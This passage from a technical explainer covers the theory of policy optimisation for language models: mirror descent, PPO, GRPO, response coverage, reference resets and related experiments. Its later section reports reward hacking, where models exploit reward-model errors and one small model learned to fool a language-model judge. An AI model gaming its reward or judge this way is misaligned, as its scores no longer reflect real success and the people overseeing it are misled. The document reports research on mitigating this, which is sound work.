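With bandit feedback, the amount of data needed can also grow exponentially with the horizon. Suppose a secret code consists of 20 binary actions, and the agent earns a reward of 1 at the end of an episode only if it plays the whole code. Each step after the first has two possible states, one meaning that the agent is still following the code and the other that it has made a mistake. Before each episode, the opponent flips a coin for every step to decide which state has which meaning.

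The states look like random coin flips to the agent whatever it does, so it learns nothing until it earns the reward. Trying one code after another takes about 524,000 episodes on average, although the problem has only 39 states and two actions. The comparator plays the code in every episode, whichever states it sees. If the transitions were fixed, each state would mean the same thing in every episode, and the agent could work out the code step by step.

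The agent no longer needs exponentially much data if it sees the complete reward and transition functions after each episode. It can then calculate how well every policy would have done and run Hedge over all deterministic policies. The regret is at most $H\sqrt{KS\ln A/2}$. In the running example, this bound is about 107,000, but the algorithm would have to store $10^{100}$ weights.

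## Does the theory explain PPO and the training of language models?

The theory only partly explains PPO and its relatives. Like mirror descent, they limit how far each update moves the policy, but they don't take the exact mirror descent step, so the regret bounds don't apply to them directly. For language models, proofs from November 2026 cover simplified versions of these algorithms, provided that a KL penalty keeps each new policy close to the latest policy instead of the original model. Experiments support this choice of penalty in some settings, but the results also fit other explanations.

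### TRPO, PPO and GRPO beside mirror descent

Trust region policy optimisation (TRPO) and proximal policy optimisation (PPO) both collect a batch of experience with the current policy $\pi_t$ and estimate the advantage $\hat A$ of each action taken. They then look for a policy $\pi$ that makes the good actions more likely. Both use the ratio $w=\pi(a\mid s)/\pi_t(a\mid s)$, which measures how much an action's probability has changed.

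TRPO maximises the average of $w\hat A$, subject to a cap $\delta$ on the average KL divergence between the old and new policies. Mirror descent penalises the divergence instead of capping it. For a small $\delta$, this difference mostly affects the step size. TRPO's solution is then an NPG step, which for tabular softmax policies is a Hedge update with a learning rate of about $\sqrt{2\delta/\mathbb E[\hat A^2]}$. With $\delta=0.01$, the rate is 1.4 when advantages are typically 0.1 and 14 when they are typically 0.01.

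PPO drops the cap and maximises the average of

$$\min\big\{w\hat A,\;\mathrm{clip}(w,1-c,1+c)\,\hat A\big\},$$

where the clip function confines $w$ to the given range. With $c=0.2$, a good action stops contributing to the gradient once its probability has risen by 20%. As *The Definitive Guide to Policy Gradients in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) explains, clipping acts only on changes that would improve the objective. If a good action has become less likely, its gradient remains and can correct the mistake.

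At the start of a batch every ratio is 1, so PPO's first gradient step is an ordinary policy gradient step. Clipping matters only when the agent reuses the batch for further steps. A KL penalty pulls the policy back when it has moved too far, whereas clipping only removes the gradient of the affected action. All actions share the network's weights, so the gradients of other actions can still move its ratio further from 1. *Simple Policy Optimization* (2024) argues that clipping therefore can't enforce a trust region, meaning a limit on the distance from the old policy.

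*Implementation Matters in Deep Policy Gradients* (2020) tracked the KL divergence between successive policies and found that TRPO kept to its limit, while PPO's behaviour depended heavily on how the optimisation was run rather than on the clipped objective itself. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), PPO had the highest average reward on 30 of 49 Atari games among the methods tested. The reason is hard to identify because good implementations also contain many smaller details that affect performance. Limiting how far the policy moves does seem to help, since *Truly Proximal Policy Optimization* (2019) reports much better results from variants that restrict this more effectively.

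Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) adapts PPO to language models. It samples several responses to the same prompt and uses their average reward as the baseline, so it needs no value network. If one of four responses receives a reward of 1 and the others receive 0, the advantage is 0.75 for the first and −0.25 for each of the others, before any rescaling.

| Method | Limit on change | Measured from | Update |
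|---|---|---|---|
| Mirror descent | KL penalty in every state | latest policy | exact solution |
| TRPO | cap on average KL divergence | latest policy | approximate NPG step |
| PPO | clipped ratios | latest policy | several gradient steps per batch |
| GRPO | clipped ratios and a KL penalty | latest policy for the ratios, often a fixed model for the penalty | one or more gradient steps per batch |

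### Language model training as a one-step problem

The simplest model of this training treats a prompt $x$ as the state and a complete response $y$ as the action. The episode then ends with a reward $r(x,y)$ between 0 and 1. The reward can come from a program that checks the answer, or from a reward model, which is a network trained to predict human preferences. Let $J(\pi)$ be the expected reward, averaged over prompts. The usual objective is

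$$J(\pi)-\frac1\eta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{base}}),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$ is the model before this stage of training. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the penalty discourages the policy from exploiting errors in the reward model.

Several difficulties of longer problems disappear here. A response's Q-value is simply its reward, and the policy has no influence on which prompts come next. Hedge would therefore see the same rewards in every round, and after $t$ updates from the base model it would give

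$$\pi_t(y\mid x)\propto\pi_{\mathrm{base}}(y\mid x)\,e^{t\eta r(x,y)}.$$

The new difficulty is the number of actions. With responses of 1,000 tokens and a vocabulary of 100,000, $\ln A$ is about 11,500. But training starts from the base model rather than a uniform policy, so the comparator's KL divergence from the base model can replace $\ln A$ in the bound. If the base model solves a problem once in 100 tries, this divergence is only $\ln100$, or about 4.6.

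### Response coverage

Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training*, build their analysis on this advantage. Let $Y^\star_x$ be the set of responses to prompt $x$ with the highest reward. They define response coverage as

$$\mathcal C(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\left[\frac{1}{\pi(Y_x^\star\mid x)}\right],$$

the average number of tries the policy needs to produce a best response. Smaller is better. If a model succeeds half the time on one prompt and once in 100 tries on another, its coverage is $(2+100)/2=51$.

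The telescoping KL argument then bounds the gap after $T$ exact Hedge updates by

$$J^\star-J(\pi_T)\le\frac{\ln\mathcal C(\pi_{\mathrm{base}})}{\eta T}.$$

With a coverage of 51 and $\eta=1$, the gap is at most 0.01 after 394 updates.

A simpler way to use a good base model is to draw $N$ responses and keep the best. This fails with probability at most $\mathcal C(\pi_{\mathrm{base}})/N$. Huang and colleagues want a comparable guarantee for training. They call an algorithm *coverage-preserving* if the numbers of gradient steps and sampled responses it needs grow only polynomially with $\mathcal C(\pi_{\mathrm{base}})$, $1/\varepsilon$ and the complexity of the policy class.

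### How reward can rise while coverage collapses

Huang and colleagues prove that REINFORCE, the ordinary policy gradient method behind PPO and GRPO, doesn't have this property, using a problem with one prompt and a separate softmax parameter for each response.

| Response | Reward | Probability under the base model |
|---|---|---|
| Best | 1 | 1/6 |
| Runner-up | 1 − 3ε | 1/3 |
| About 1/ε worthless responses | 0 | 1/2 in total |

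The base model has a coverage of 6, so it finds the best response easily. With exact gradients, training goes as follows:

1. Each parameter moves in proportion to its response's probability times its advantage. The two good responses both start with an advantage of about ½, so the runner-up's parameter rises twice as fast.
2. The parameters of the worthless responses hardly fall, because each of these responses is so rare. To displace them, the two good parameters have to rise a long way, and the runner-up extends its lead as they do.
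3. The expected reward increases throughout, but almost all of it soon comes from the runner-up. The probability of the best response falls to roughly $e^{-1/(4\sqrt\varepsilon)}$.
4. The best response is now so rare that softmax policy gradient needs exponentially many steps to bring it back.

In MDPs, softmax policy gradient was slow because of a long chain of states, but this example has only one state. Learning is slow here only if the initial policy is non-uniform, since from a uniform policy the best response would have the largest gradient throughout.

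A KL penalty to the base model doesn't prevent the collapse. A policy within $\varepsilon$ of optimal must make the best response at least twice as likely as the runner-up, reversing the base model's preference. The penalty allows this only if its weight $1/\eta$ is at most $3\varepsilon/\ln4$, or about 0.02 for $\varepsilon=0.01$. Such a weak penalty noticeably counteracts the collapse only when coverage is already exponentially worse.

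The full theorem gives explicit constants. The table uses the largest learning rate the theorem allows, 0.2, and shows the minimum number of steps before the gap stays below $\varepsilon$.

| ε | Coverage reaches at least | Minimum steps with KL penalty | Minimum steps without penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1.7 | 1 | 16 |
| 0.001 | 390 | 680 | 4 × 10²⁵ |
| 0.0001 | 10¹⁰ | 6 × 10¹⁰ | 10²⁷⁰ |

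The bound is almost uninformative at $\varepsilon=0.01$. Even if the policy collapses and gets stuck on the runner-up, it loses only about $3\varepsilon$ of reward in this example. The theorem shows that gaining the last fraction of a percent of reward can take exponentially long, not that training stalls far from the optimum.

To make the effect easier to see, Huang and colleagues also ran a modified problem in which the second-best response earns 0.8 and the best response starts with probability 1/16. REINFORCE with a KL penalty to the base model went through a long plateau and took 7,364 gradient steps to reach a reward of 0.99.

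### Resetting the reference

The remedy is to move the reference. *Approximate policy mirror descent* (APMD), as Huang and colleagues call it, repeats two steps:

1. Make the latest policy $\pi_t$ the new reference for the KL penalty.
2. Take gradient steps on $J(\pi)-\frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)$ until the policy is close to the maximiser, which is proportional to $\pi_t(y\mid x)\,e^{\eta r(x,y)}$.

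This maximiser is exactly the Hedge update, which rarity does not slow down, so the best response always gains on the runner-up.

After $t$ exact updates, the policy is the same as the best policy under a fixed reference with a penalty $t$ times weaker. Resetting the reference therefore changes how training reaches a policy, but not which policies it can reach. With resets, each penalty can be strong enough to keep the policy near its current reference, where the gradients are informative, while many small improvements still add up to a large one.

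On the modified problem, exact Hedge with the paper's setting would take 30 updates to reach a reward of 0.99. APMD with 100 gradient steps between resets reached it after 2,911 steps, during its thirtieth round. With 10 steps between resets it took only 520 steps, although each round was further from the exact update.

Resetting after every gradient step would remove the benefit. The KL divergence and its gradient are both zero immediately after a reset, so the algorithm would be REINFORCE without a penalty.

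The updates don't have to be exact. If each new policy's KL divergence from its target is at most

$$\frac{1}{64\,\mathcal C(\pi_{\mathrm{base}})\,T^2\ln(eT)},$$

then the final gap is at most $\ln(2\,\mathcal C(\pi_{\mathrm{base}}))/(\eta T)$. For most prompts, every policy along the way also produces a best response at least half as often as the base model. With 1,000 rounds, "most" means at least 82%. The tolerance is very strict, however. For a coverage of 100, $\eta=1$ and a gap of 0.01, it is about $8\times10^{-11}$.

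### Guarantees for PPO, GRPO, Kimi and Rebel variants

Huang and colleagues then bound the work needed to meet this tolerance. Their main results assume softmax policies over $d$ fixed features of the prompt and response, with rewards linear in the same features. This resembles training only the last layer of a pretrained network.

PPO-NoClip is a simplified version of PPO or GRPO. It reuses each batch for many gradient steps, corrects for the changing policy with the ratios $w$, and uses a KL penalty to the latest policy but no clipping. With $\eta=1/B$, where $B$ bounds the size of the rewards that the features can express, the penalty alone keeps the ratios below a constant.

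PPO-Lite adds clipping but keeps the penalty. The guarantee covers any finite policy class that contains the exact targets, but assumes that the optimiser solves each clipped problem. Clipping limits the influence of large ratios on the estimates, so the agent needs less data when the ratios are not otherwise controlled. The theorem's clipping range, about 0.14 to 7.4, is far wider than PPO's usual 0.8 to 1.2, and a stronger penalty calls for a tighter range.

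Other algorithms fit the target by regression. Taking logarithms of the Hedge update gives

$$\frac1\eta\ln\frac{\pi_{t+1}(y\mid x)}{\pi_t(y\mid x)}=r(x,y)-b^\star(x),\qquad b^\star(x)=\frac1\eta\ln\mathbb E_{y'\sim\pi_t}\big[e^{\eta r(x,y')}\big].$$

The algorithm can therefore train the log-ratio on the left to match the reward minus a baseline. Moonshot AI's language models Kimi K1.5 and K2 use this approach with the average reward in place of $b^\star$. Huang and colleagues analyse that version as KimiPO. They also analyse KimiPO-Norm, which estimates $b^\star$ from extra responses. Rebel-OnPolicy takes two responses to the same prompt and subtracts one's equation from the other's, which cancels the baseline. Under the linear assumptions, the exact solution of Rebel-OnPolicy is an NPG step.

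The table omits constants, logarithms and factors of $B$, and writes $\mathcal C$ for the coverage of the base model.

| Variant | Gradient steps | Sampled responses |
|---|---|---|
| PPO-NoClip | $\mathcal C/\varepsilon^3$ | $d\,\mathcal C/\varepsilon^3$ |
| PPO-Lite | assumes an optimiser | $\mathcal C\ln\lvert\Pi\rvert/\varepsilon^3$ for $\lvert\Pi\rvert$ policies |
| KimiPO | $\mathcal C^{5/4}/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ | $d\,\mathcal C^{5/4}/\varepsilon^{7/2}$ |
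| KimiPO-Norm | $\mathcal C/\varepsilon^3$ | $d\,\mathcal C^{3/2}/\varepsilon^4$ |
| Rebel-OnPolicy | $\mathcal C/\varepsilon^3$ | $\mathcal C/\varepsilon^3$ |

For a coverage of 100 and $\varepsilon=0.01$, the smallest of these bounds is $10^8$ gradient steps. KimiPO has a worse rate because its baseline, the average reward, is biased. A stronger penalty reduces the bias but also reduces the progress made in each round.

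Treating a response as one action obscures how small changes in token probabilities compound in practice. If every token in a 1,000-token response becomes 1% more likely, the probability of the whole response rises by a factor of about 21,000, far outside the range to which the theory limits probability ratios. The proofs also don't cover tasks with many rounds of interaction, such as those AI agents perform.

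### Replacing the normaliser with the average reward

The average reward can be a poor approximation to $b^\star$. Suppose a model solves a problem 10% of the time, rewards are 0 or 1, and the KL penalty has weight $1/\eta=0.05$. Then $b^\star$ is about 0.88, while the average reward is 0.1. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization*, work out what the algorithm does in such cases.

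In this example, the regression targets correspond to multiplying the probability of each correct response by $e^{18}$ and that of each wrong one by $e^{-2}$. No policy can match both targets, because its probabilities would add up to far more than 1. The best fit multiplies the probabilities by about 9 and 0.11, respectively, so the model's success rate rises from 10% to 90%. The exact Hedge update would leave about two wrong answers in 100 million.

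Xu and colleagues prove that this best fit maximises, for each prompt,

$$\mathbb E_{\pi}[r]-\frac1\eta\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_t)-\frac{\eta\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb E_{\pi_t}\Big[\Big(\frac{\pi}{\pi_t}-1\Big)^2\Big],$$

where $\lambda$ is the number that makes the probabilities sum to 1. The algorithm is thus still a form of mirror descent, with an extra penalty on large changes in probability. For rewards of 0 and 1, the extra penalty doesn't vanish as the KL penalty gets weaker. It is also especially cautious about wrong responses early in training, when the model rarely succeeds.

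This caution helps when the algorithm sees only a few responses per prompt. Suppose one of 16 responses is correct, and the algorithm computes each response's baseline from the other 15. If the baseline is an estimate of $b^\star$, the target probability of each wrong response is about 32 million times lower than its old probability. If the baseline is the average reward, the target is 26% of the old probability. Without the one lucky success, both methods would have left all the probabilities unchanged.

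Xu and colleagues tested the method on mathematics problems with two open models, Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-30B-A3B-Base. Each round collected 16 responses to each of 512 prompts and used them for 16 gradient steps on separate parts of the batch. The scores are the average percentage of correct answers over 32 attempts per problem on the 2024 and 2025 AIME, a US mathematics competition.

| Method | 7B model | 30B model |
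|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 13.8 | 32.2 |
| GSPO, a variant that clips ratios of whole responses | 13.8 | 44.0 |
| Policy gradient with fresh data for every step | 18.5 | not reported |
| Average-reward mirror descent | 17.6 to 19.6 | 42.6 to 44.0 |

The ranges cover KL weights from 0.005 to 0.02 for the smaller model and from 0.01 to 0.1 for the larger. The version with an estimated $b^\star$ was highly unstable and could collapse even with a much stronger penalty, as one would expect from the analysis.

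It is less clear that mirror descent itself explains the gains. Policy gradient using only fresh data did nearly as well on the 7B model, so GRPO's trouble there may come from how it handles old data. The main advantage of average-reward mirror descent over policy gradient with fresh data was speed. It took 0.0126 milliseconds per token instead of 0.0569, because generating responses in large batches is faster.

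The experiments are also far from the conditions of the KimiPO theorem. The theorem requires a KL weight above 1. The 7B model was trained for 495 rounds, or 7,920 gradient steps, while the bound in the earlier example is more than $10^8$. The success of these runs therefore neither confirms nor contradicts that bound.

### Experiments with reference resets

Developers began resetting the reference before anyone had proved that resetting preserves coverage. *Scaling Up RL* (2025) periodically replaces the reference with a recent copy of the policy and restarts the optimiser. According to the paper, the KL term otherwise comes to dominate the objective in long runs, so the updates shrink. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) also attributes stalls after a few hundred steps to the accumulated divergence from a fixed reference.

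Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, compared resets with a fixed reference more directly. They used a trained reward model to teach models to summarise Reddit posts, and a separate, larger reward model to judge the summaries. The table shows how often the judge preferred the model's summary to the reference summary.

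| Model | GRPO, fixed reference | GRPO with resets |
|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 62.2% | 78.1% |
| Pythia 2.8B | 68.5% | 76.4% |
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 54.1% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 82.5% | 82.0% |

In the test on Pythia 1B, weakening the penalty to a fixed reference did not match the resets. This counts against the idea that resets help only by loosening the penalty, and agrees with the theory that the path matters. Results were mixed on a second task, following general instructions. Resets won 17.4%, 27.1% and 49.2% of comparisons for models of three sizes, compared with 16.9%, 27.6% and 52.8% for a fixed reference.

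Ackermann and colleagues explain the gains differently. They think training for long enough between resets leads the policy to flat regions, where small changes in its parameters hardly affect the reward. They argue that reward models are more accurate there, and that sharp peaks often come from errors the policy has learned to exploit. In a Pythia run, the gradient spiked after each reset and then shrank, and the reward model's error fell as the gradient shrank.

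They then penalised large gradients and removed the KL penalty. This method won 18.5%, 29.2% and 59.2% of comparisons on the instruction task, more than either KL method at every size. Coverage collapse can't explain the reward model's errors, since Huang and colleagues assume the reward is correct. Both explanations could be true, because a policy can lose good responses and exploit a faulty reward in the same run.

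The quality of the reward also affects whether a KL penalty to a fixed model is useful. On school mathematics problems with a rule-based checker, a 0.5B model reached 52.1% accuracy without a penalty and 44.2% with one. When a language model judged the answers instead, a 1.5B model reached 55.5% with a penalty but fell to 1.9% without one, because it learned to fool the judge.

One result looks like a mild loss of coverage. On harder mathematics problems with a rule-based reward, GRPO without regularisation raised accuracy on the most difficult group from 11.7% to 15.2% in 250 steps, but accuracy then fell to 14.3% by step 1,000. Between steps 250 and 1,000, accuracy on the easiest group rose from 87.0% to 87.9%. Accuracy on the most difficult group never fell below its starting level, so this was far from the collapse in the theorem.

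Some successful systems use no KL penalty. Huang and colleagues cite DAPO and Open-Reasoner-Zero, two recipes for training models to reason that rely on clipped objectives. They also note that many recipes take only one to four gradient steps per batch, too few to approximate a mirror descent update closely. It is still an open problem whether clipping alone can preserve coverage.
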